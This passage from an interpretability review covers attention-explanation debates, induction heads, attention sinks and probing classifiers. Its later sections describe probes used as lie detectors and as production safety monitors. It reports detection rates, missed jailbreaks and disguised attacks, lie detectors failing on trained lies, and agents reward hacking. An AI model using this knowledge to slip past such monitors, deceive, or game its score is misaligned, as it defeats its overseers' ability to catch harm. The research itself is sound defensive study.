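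They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare each text's ranking of words by attention with its ranking by gradient. The average was 0.37 on the IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Comparing attention with the effect of deleting each word gave similar results. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, the figures for both datasets rose to about 0.65. The LSTM was evidently part of the problem, because its attention weights apply to hidden states, and the hidden state at a word also contains information about the surrounding words.

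Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change a model's prediction. They froze the rest of the model and randomly shuffled the weights 100 times per text. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and often found them. In one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the adversarial ones on "was", but the predicted probability that the review was negative was the same. Shuffling the weights for this review typically changed the output by only 0.006. The main exception was the diagnosis of diabetes from hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, the evidence was probably in a few words, and moving attention away from them did change the output.

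Serrano and Smith (2019), working independently, set a lower standard in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They tested only whether attention weights show which hidden states matter to later layers, and did not consider the original words. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic and predicted review ratings. When they set the largest attention weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one, the predicted label stayed the same in the vast majority of cases. The largest weight usually mattered more than a randomly chosen one, but often by very little.

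Serrano and Smith also removed hidden states one by one until the model's predicted label changed, ordering them first by attention and then by gradient. A better ranking should need fewer removals. In all 16 models whose hidden states mixed in information from other words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without such mixing, attention generally did as well as gradients or better, which matches Jain and Wallace's result for their simple network. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, a milder claim than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper.

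### "Attention is not not Explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the finding that attention correlates poorly with other measures and focused on the adversarial weights. They mainly objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them. Jain and Wallace had constructed each adversarial heat map separately for a single text, and no trained model had produced it. An average IMDb review has 179 words and the model outputs only one number, so it would be surprising if no alternative weights gave a similar output.

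Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention at all, by training versions in which every word had equal weight. On the two news datasets, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell by less than 0.01. They dropped those datasets because we learn little about attention by shuffling weights that a model does not need. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting weights, to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, so the adversarial weights for those patients are less impressive.

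Then they trained a complete adversarial model $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original model $b$ while attending elsewhere:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD measures the distance between the two models' predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. On all four remaining datasets, this method produced models with the usual accuracy and clearly different attention, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had reached by working on each text separately.

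One more test supported the ordinary weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed fixed attention weights on a small network that processes each word in isolation and measured its F1 score:

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST film reviews | IMDb film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
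| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The attention weights from the ordinary LSTM were more useful than those the small network learned for itself, and on three of the four datasets the adversarial weights were far worse. The ordinary weights therefore contain information about which words indicate the right answer. But this is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because a word can be a good clue to the label even if this LSTM didn't rely on it.

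### Why nobody won

By the end of 2019 the two sides agreed on most of the facts. Attention correlated weakly with other measures in LSTMs, and models could make the same predictions with different attention. They disagreed about what counts as an explanation. For Jain and Wallace, a heat map explains a prediction if the highlighted words are responsible for it. "Waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible, so if both maps fit the prediction equally well, neither explains it. Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention offers an explanation rather than the only one. They cited definitions of an explanation as a plausible account of a decision, like the reasons people give for their actions afterwards. By that standard, a second explanation does not refute the first, and researchers can test a heat map by showing it to people.

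Both sides made concessions. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that several explanations might be valid at once and that gradients are not a gold standard. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that anyone seeking a single faithful explanation of a model should be wary of attention. Most of the remaining disagreement fits the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg published the following year. A similar dispute has since arisen over the reasoning that language models write out before answering.

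No later experiment settled the question, partly because the evidence varied. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work that found the answer depends heavily on the task, and notes that both sides had relied mainly on experiments rather than theory. The models used in the dispute also went out of fashion, and Serrano and Smith had warned that attention with many heads might behave differently. Other researchers lost interest in the question. *Order in the Court* (2021) recounts that Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already existed. But Adebayo and colleagues' findings had raised doubts about those methods too.

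### Attention that misleads on purpose

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered a developer who wants to hide something. They trained classifiers to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. During training they added a penalty for attention to words such as "she" and "Mr.":

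$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \alpha_t\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of forbidden words. In a BERT classifier, the average share of attention on gendered words fell from 13.9% to 0.01%, while accuracy stayed at 97.2%. Without access to those words, BERT reached only 95.0%, so the manipulated model was still using them.

Pruthi and colleagues then showed heat maps from LSTM classifiers to three graduate students, with 50 examples for each kind of attention. With ordinary attention, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated attention, the figure was 0%, although the classifier still relied on gender. They also rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4. The sample was tiny, but the effect on the students' judgments about gender was about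 as large as it could be.

The models used the information in different ways that their attention weights did not show. The LSTMs moved it into neighbouring words before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on all pronouns to zero in a related task, identifying a person's gender from pronouns, an LSTM still got over 99% right. A simpler model could not move information between words, so training made the pronouns' vectors much longer, which let them contribute a lot despite their tiny attention weights.

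That trick points to a flaw in ordinary attention maps too. The output of a transformer head is a sum of terms $a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$, and a map shows only the $a_{ij}$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the whole term:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O \rVert$$

Attention weights can misrepresent how much each token contributes to a head's output, because the contribution also depends on the length of the token's transformed vector. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a full stop whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to "not", whose transformed vector has length 4. The full stop contributes 0.08 and "not" contributes 0.4, even though the full stop has the larger weight. Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, where many heads put heavy weight on punctuation and on the special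 token that separates sentences, although the transformed vectors of those tokens were short. Saphra and Wiegreffe count accounting for vector length among the longstanding solutions to known problems with attention, along with methods that trace how earlier layers have mixed the words together. None of these corrections shows whether later layers use what the head contributes.

### What individual heads do

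Meanwhile, other researchers pursued the more modest goal of describing what each attention head does across many sentences, rather than using attention to explain a prediction.

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found recognisable patterns in some of BERT's attention heads. Some heads attend to the next or previous token. Another links direct objects to their verbs and picks out the correct verb about 87% of the time, although nobody had trained BERT to do this. The evidence was only correlational.

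In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) tested which attention heads mattered in a translation model by removing them. They first identified heads that attend to adjacent words, heads that follow grammatical relations, and one that attends to the rarest words in a sentence. They then trained the model to switch off as many heads as it could without translating much worse. The specialised heads were generally the last to be switched off. In translation from English to Russian, removing 38 of the 48 heads in the part of the model that processes the source sentence lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points, a difference that is hard to notice.

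*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the move from visualising attention heads to intervening on them as a paradigm shift. Voita and colleagues made that move while the argument over heat maps was still going on.

### Induction heads

The best-known heads in large language models are induction heads, which continue patterns that have occurred before. Elhage and colleagues described them in small models in 2021, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied them at length in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Given a text of the form "A B … A", an induction head raises the probability of B. If a model has seen "Ada Byron" and later comes to "Ada", the mechanism works like this:

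1. In an early layer, at the position of "Byron", a previous-token head attends one step back and adds information about "Ada" to the residual stream. The vector at "Byron" now also records that the token before it was "Ada".
2. In a later layer, at the second "Ada", the induction head computes a query $x_i W_Q$ that matches positions whose previous token was "Ada".
3. The key $x_j W_K$ at "Byron" contains exactly that information, so the dot product is large and most of the attention goes to "Byron".
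4. The head copies information about "Byron" to the second "Ada" through $W_V$ and $W_O$, which raises the score of "Byron" as the next token.

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers, so a single-layer model cannot form it this way. It also works on sequences the model has never seen. Researchers can identify induction heads by feeding a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and measuring how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence.

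Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The ability improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads appeared. When they changed the architecture so that each key automatically included the preceding token, even one-layer models showed this abrupt improvement. In small models without feed-forward layers, switching off the induction heads removed most of the ability. They acknowledged that their evidence for larger models was mainly correlational.

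Unlike the heat maps of 2019, this explanation gives a reason for the attention pattern and makes predictions about new inputs that researchers can test by intervening. It is still incomplete. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the strictest definition of a mechanistic explanation also requires showing how the model detects a repeated pattern and how it gets from the attended token to its prediction.

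### Attention sinks

In many heads of a large language model, the first token of the text receives the most attention, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) came across this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* while trying to save memory. A model stores the keys and values ($x_j W_K$ and $x_j W_V$) of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. When Xiao and colleagues kept these only for the most recent part of a long text, the predictions became much worse as soon as the entries for the first tokens were gone. Keeping the entries for just the first four tokens, along with the recent ones, restored the quality of the predictions. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks worked almost as well, so their content hardly mattered.

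The likely cause is the softmax, which forces a head's weights to sum to one. A head must therefore put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is available from every later position. If the vector the head takes from that token is short, the head adds almost nothing to the stream. Clark and colleagues gave much the same explanation for BERT in 2019, after finding that heads put a large share of their attention on the token that separates sentences and that changing this attention had little effect on the output.

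Later experiments support this account. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained models of up to a billion weights whose attention weights did not have to sum to one, and the sinks did not appear. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, have an extra learned number $b$ in each head's softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

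where $s_{ij}$ is the score before the softmax. If all the scores are low compared with $b$, the weights sum to nearly zero and the head can do nothing without using a token as a dump.

Sinks are the clearest case in attention maps of a high weight that does not mean importance. Deleting the first token and rerunning the model usually does little harm, because the next token then comes first and becomes the sink. The model needs a sink, but it hardly matters which token serves as one.

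### Explaining why a head attends where it does

An attention map shows where a head attends without showing what about the two tokens caused it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this at Anthropic. Suppose one can write each hidden state as a sum of features, directions $d_a$ that each stand for some property, with strengths $n_a$. The score before the softmax then splits into contributions from pairs of features, apart from a scaling factor and whatever the features fail to capture:

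$$s_{ij} \propto (x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K) \approx \sum_{a,b} n_a(i)\, n_b(j)\, (d_a W_Q)\cdot(d_b W_K)$$

For the induction head above, the largest contribution should come from pairing the feature "this token is Ada" at the second "Ada" with the feature "the previous token was Ada" at "Byron". Kamath and colleagues add these pairwise contributions to attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a particular input. Earlier attribution graphs took the attention pattern as given.

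Luger, Kamath and colleagues (May 2026) presented *HeadVis*, an interactive tool for browsing attention heads. The user picks a head and sees the texts on which it is most active, its attention patterns, and measures such as an induction score and a previous-token score. The code, Anthropic's *headvis*, can also break down a link between two tokens into pairs of features. A month later, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version on Neuronpedia that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

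These tools address one of the objections from 2019 because they connect attention to the contents of the hidden states rather than to the input tokens at those positions. But they have new weaknesses. The breakdown depends on the quality of the features, and it explains a token's score before the softmax, while the token's final weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

### Which warnings people heeded

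Researchers have largely accepted that they need to check attention patterns by intervening on the model. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that researchers in mechanistic interpretability still use attention patterns as saliency maps, but more often confirm the results causally. For example, in work on the circuit that identifies which person in a sentence receives an object, researchers use attention patterns to form hypotheses about what a head does, then intervene to test whether the model depends on it.

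Wiegreffe and Pinter advised training several models to measure how much attention varies between them by chance. This advice has been harder to follow. They could train eight LSTMs in hours on one processor, but nobody can do that with a frontier model. Researchers can compare different models or use families such as Pythia, but a description of one head in one large model usually has no baseline for chance variation.

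Tests with human users have carried over least into later work. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to use LIME's explanations to choose between classifiers and to spot an untrustworthy one, and Pruthi and colleagues measured how badly a heat map could mislead its readers. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reported extensive experiments on whether attention maps helped people understand a model, and concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation. Later work on heads has relied mostly on interventions and numerical scores. One reason is that the audience changed from judges, doctors and loan applicants to other researchers, who can run an experiment if they doubt a picture. But researchers themselves had trusted guided backpropagation because its pictures looked right.

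## Probing classifiers and their return as monitors

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a model's activations. If it succeeds on new text, the activations contain information about that property. According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019. Critics then showed that a probe's success proves much less than it seems to. The method survived, and AI companies now use probes to screen users' requests to their models.

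### A probing experiment, step by step

A researcher might want to know whether BERT's hidden states encode a word's part of speech. "Film" is a noun in "The film was not good" but a verb in "They film at night", so a list of words and their usual labels would get one of them wrong.

1. The researcher takes text in which linguists have labelled every word. The Penn Treebank, a standard collection, has 45 labels and nearly 40,000 training sentences.
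2. They run each sentence through BERT and save the hidden state $h_i$ of every word at one layer. BERT's own weights stay frozen, since further training could add the very information they are looking for.
3. They train the probe to predict each word's label from its hidden state alone.
4. They measure the probe's accuracy on sentences it was not trained on, and repeat the experiment for other layers.

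A linear probe has the form

$$p(y_i = k \mid h_i) = \operatorname{softmax}_k(A h_i + b)$$

For the smaller BERT, $A$ has 45 rows of 768 numbers. Each row is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe gives the highest score to the label whose direction best matches $h_i$. Many researchers instead used probes with one or two layers of neurons between the hidden state and the label. These probes can find properties that no single direction captures.

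### Trees and a pipeline inside BERT

Probes can also look for structure that connects words. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees. One common analysis of "The film was not good" attaches "film", "was" and "not" to "good", and "The" to "film". "The" is then three links away from "not". Hewitt and Manning trained a single matrix $B$ so that the squared distance between two transformed hidden states matched the number of links between the words:

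$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

From these distances, they could reconstruct about four fifths of the parse-tree links for BERT, but far fewer for a network with untrained weights. BERT's pre-training did not include parse trees.

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) investigated where in BERT linguistic information is found. Older language software labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom, and finally identified which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). The paper trained probes for eight tasks of this kind on the 24-layer BERT and used two methods to find which layers held the information for each task.

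The first method gives the probe a weighted average of all layers. The weights $s^{(\ell)}$ sum to one, and training sets them along with the rest of the probe. Their centre of gravity summarises which layers the probe relies on. The second method trains a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and records the improvement $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ from adding layer $\ell$:

$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s^{(\ell)}, \qquad \bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

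Both methods put the tasks in roughly the traditional order, with parts of speech first and coreference last. But most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. Even without context, the probe labeled 89% of parts of speech correctly.

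The order also held only on average. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled "Toronto" as a place. Probes on later layers identified Toronto as the target of "smoked", and the label then changed to an organisation, the sports team. In a strict pipeline, a later stage would not change the result of an earlier one.

The averages depended on which examples went into them. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) examined context length, meaning how much of the sentence a prediction requires. Coreference often links distant words, so it may appear to be a "late" task only because its examples have long contexts. Varying the mix of context lengths produced 196 different orderings of the same seven tasks. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, concluded that the evidence for a separation by layers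 was inconclusive, though they did find other linguistic regularities.

The broad pattern has held up in newer models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Echoes of BERT*, probed 25 models, including members of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and again found syntax in earlier layers than discourse. So local syntax tends to be readable in early layers across a range of transformers. Probes alone cannot establish the stronger claim that the model carries out linguistic analysis in stages. Tenney and colleagues warned that finding a pattern does not show how the model uses it.

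### How much the probe learns by itself

Some of the information a probe appears to find might come from its own training. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) ran probes on untrained recurrent networks with random weights. With plenty of labelled data, these probes did surprisingly well at identifying parts of speech. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can memorise which vectors go with which labels. The advantage of the trained networks became much clearer when the probes had less labelled data.

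Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure memorisation directly. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45, so that "film" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The hidden states can't contain such arbitrary assignments, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. A good probe should do well on the real task and badly on this control task:

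$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent predecessor of BERT. These are their figures for parts of speech, in percent:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

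The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 on the control task. When Hewitt and Liang had it predict which word each word attaches to, its accuracy was slightly higher on random attachments (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). Dropout, the most popular way to keep probes from overfitting, did not reliably help.

Their comparison of layers complicates the evidence for the pipeline. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may do better only because words are easier to identify there. A ranking of layers by accuracy can therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can memorise words from each layer.

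Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, and the best strategy is pure memorisation. A deeper problem, which Hewitt and Liang had also noted, is that a powerful enough probe can learn any task from hidden states that preserve everything about the sentence. Judged by what such a probe can learn, BERT's hidden states contain no more information about grammar than the raw text does. The information is easier to extract from them, though, so a useful measure has to account for how hard extraction is.

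Voita and Titov did this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Imagine sending someone the labels of a data set when they already have the hidden states. You send the first $t_1$ labels without compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides train a probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on through $S$ blocks:

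$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. If a few examples are enough to learn the task, the total message is short. Random labels need a much longer message, even when the final accuracies are close, because the probe has to memorise each word's label separately. Voita and Titov got a clear result with the large probe that had looked unselective, without having to tune its size.

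Low selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had the language model produce the labels, with no separate classifier on top. This method scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap would have made it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests ranked it as the most selective. This use of control tasks assumes that hidden states don't help in learning random labels, but they do help when they make words easy to identify.

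### Present in the model, but does the model use it?

None of these refinements shows whether the model uses what a probe finds, which was the problem Tenney and colleagues had raised.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that probes can detect a property a model does not need for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense could not help with the answer. Probes could still predict the property from the models' representations well above chance, partly because the models started from pretrained word vectors that already contained it.

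The obvious next step is to remove a property and see what breaks. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, supplied the tool, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which they used to remove gender from text representations. If a linear probe separates two classes along a direction $w$ of length one, subtracting that part of the hidden state makes the probe useless:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\, w$$

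After one direction is removed, a new probe may still find the same property along a different direction. INLP therefore trains a new probe on the altered hidden states, removes its direction too, and repeats until a linear probe does no better than chance. Researchers still sometimes remove only one direction, but *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that this does not test whether a model needs the property.

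Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) applied INLP to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed a property from BERT's representations, had BERT predict words from what was left, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. Removing part-of-speech information made the predictions much worse. Removing some other properties, such as where phrases begin and end, did much less damage, even though probes could detect them well. Across properties, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much BERT depended on the property.

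INLP guarantees only that linear probes cannot recover a property. The model's later layers are nonlinear and may still recover it. INLP also removes any other information that lies along the same directions. But it turned probing from a correlational method into a causal experiment, in which researchers use probes to find directions to intervene on.

### Looking for truth without labels

With large language models, researchers turned from probing for grammar to probing for truth, which had more obvious uses. A model may write something false because people on the internet often do, or because its training rewarded agreeable answers. If its activations still differed between true and false statements, a probe might detect when an answer was wrong.

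Labels are a difficulty here, since people would want such a probe most where they can't judge the answer themselves. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without any. Their contrast-consistent search takes a question such as "Is 'The film was not good' a positive review?" and builds two texts, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with "No". Exactly one of them is true, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities that sum to one, and it should not settle on one half for both:

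$$\mathcal{L} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term enforces consistency and the second enforces confidence. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't just detect the last word. Across six models and ten data sets, the method was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

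Any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal, can satisfy these conditions as well as truth does. A probe that gives $x^+$ a probability of 1 and $x^-$ a probability of 0 when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent, is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved a result of this kind and showed that it matters in practice. When one of two irrelevant words was added at random to film reviews, the method often found the word instead of the sentiment. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the method assumes that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. The paper tries to repair the method by normalising similar questions together to remove distracting features.

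Other researchers went back to training probes on labeled data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, and subtracted the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones to get a probe direction. A direction from one set of statements often worked on another, and moving activations along it could make the model treat false statements as true. This intervention is better evidence than probe accuracy because it shows that the model uses something along that direction. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had found that earlier truth probes could fail on statements negated with "not", and Bürger and colleagues later needed two directions to handle affirmative and negated statements together.

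### Probes for lies

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so a lie detector must do more than detect false statements. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, trained linear probes on a model instructed to be honest or deceptive about simple facts. They then tested the probes in settings where nobody had told the model to lie, such as a simulation in which it hides insider trading. In one test, a probe caught 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones.

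Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to replicate that figure at the UK's AI Security Institute and got 73.2%. The released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a whole response by its average score. This mismatch would hardly matter in a study of syntax, where nobody acts on a threshold.

Pooled results can hide how poorly detectors do on lies that a model wasn't told to tell. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an overall AUC of 0.94 for a detector on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing. Over 90% of the lies came from instructions to lie, so the overall figures mostly reflect how well the detector recognises a model that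 was told to deceive. On the other lies, which are the kind that worries people, the four detectors tested had AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.72.

Cooney and colleagues argue that many tests of spontaneous or trained lying are unreliable as well, because the models may not be lying. A model that has learned to deny a fact may have stopped representing it. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide something and checked that each still acted on it. One model denied knowing the user's gender, for example, but used feminine endings when it translated the user's words into French. They compared four detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest answers, where 0.5 is again guessing:

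| Detector | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The second probe reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?". The fourth detector, another language model that reads the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer), scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

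The Apollo-style probe's AUC on trained lies was 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but a threshold chosen on ordinary text no longer separated the two well. The probe also failed on models given written instructions to keep the same secrets, so training was not the main cause of its failure. The "Did you lie?" probe did well on those models, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop in performance.

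These failures resemble the old problem of probes that learn something correlated with the label. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) traces errors to role-play and to spurious cues in the training data, and builds a probe from facts where the instructions conflict with the right answer, to break the link between the two. It also describes a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues derived from "Yes" and "No" answers to "Are you being deceptive?". They reversed the expected sign of the direction because this worked better, which makes it hard to believe that the direction represents deception.

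### Monitors on live traffic

Detecting dangerous requests is easier than detecting lies, because experts can label the examples. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use probes to detect such requests. A chatbot computes its activations anyway, so reading them costs almost nothing, whereas having a second language model check every conversation could double the cost of running the chatbot. When a concept is known in advance, simple probes have also beaten sparse autoencoders. Nanda (2025), whose team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, acknowledges this in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

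In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A standard linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. That works on short prompts but not on Gemini's longest ones, which run to about a million tokens. If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt describe an attack and score 10 each, while the rest score −1, the average is −0.999 and the prompt looks harmless. Taking the highest score avoids this, but in a million tokens, a harmless one will often score high by chance. One such probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages.

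| | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short coding prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Innocent questions about security | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
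| With known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Disguised by another model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. The selected probe was roughly as good as the judge overall and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much, but it still missed two in five of the disguised attacks. Its false-alarm rate of 0.7% is also high when attacks are rare. If ten out of a million requests were attacks, the probe would flag about 7,000 harmless requests and catch at most nine attacks. It therefore makes sense to use the probe as a filter. Passing the 8% of cases where it was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

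Anthropic built its system around the same idea. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that draws on every layer of Claude and scores the conversation as Claude writes, looking for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training labels apply to whole conversations, so a harmful one may begin with many harmless tokens. To avoid penalising the probe for scoring those correctly, Cunningham and colleagues weight the error at each token $t$ by the probe's own smoothed score $\bar z_t$:

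$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual error measure for yes-or-no predictions, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores. Tokens that look harmless barely affect the loss, while a single confident false alarm raises it sharply.

This probe missed about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 jailbreak attempts by human testers, at a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary chats. In the full system, conversations with a high probe score go to a second classifier, and a weighted sum of both scores determines whether to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Testers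 spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. The system adds about 1% to computation, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

Probes may also help monitor the models themselves. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire reports building probes to detect when an agent games its score instead of doing its task. The finding is that an internal signal accompanies the behaviour, which is a weaker claim than the title makes. Demand for such monitors is growing because models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, so a monitor that reads only text has less evidence to use.

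### Which of the old objections still apply

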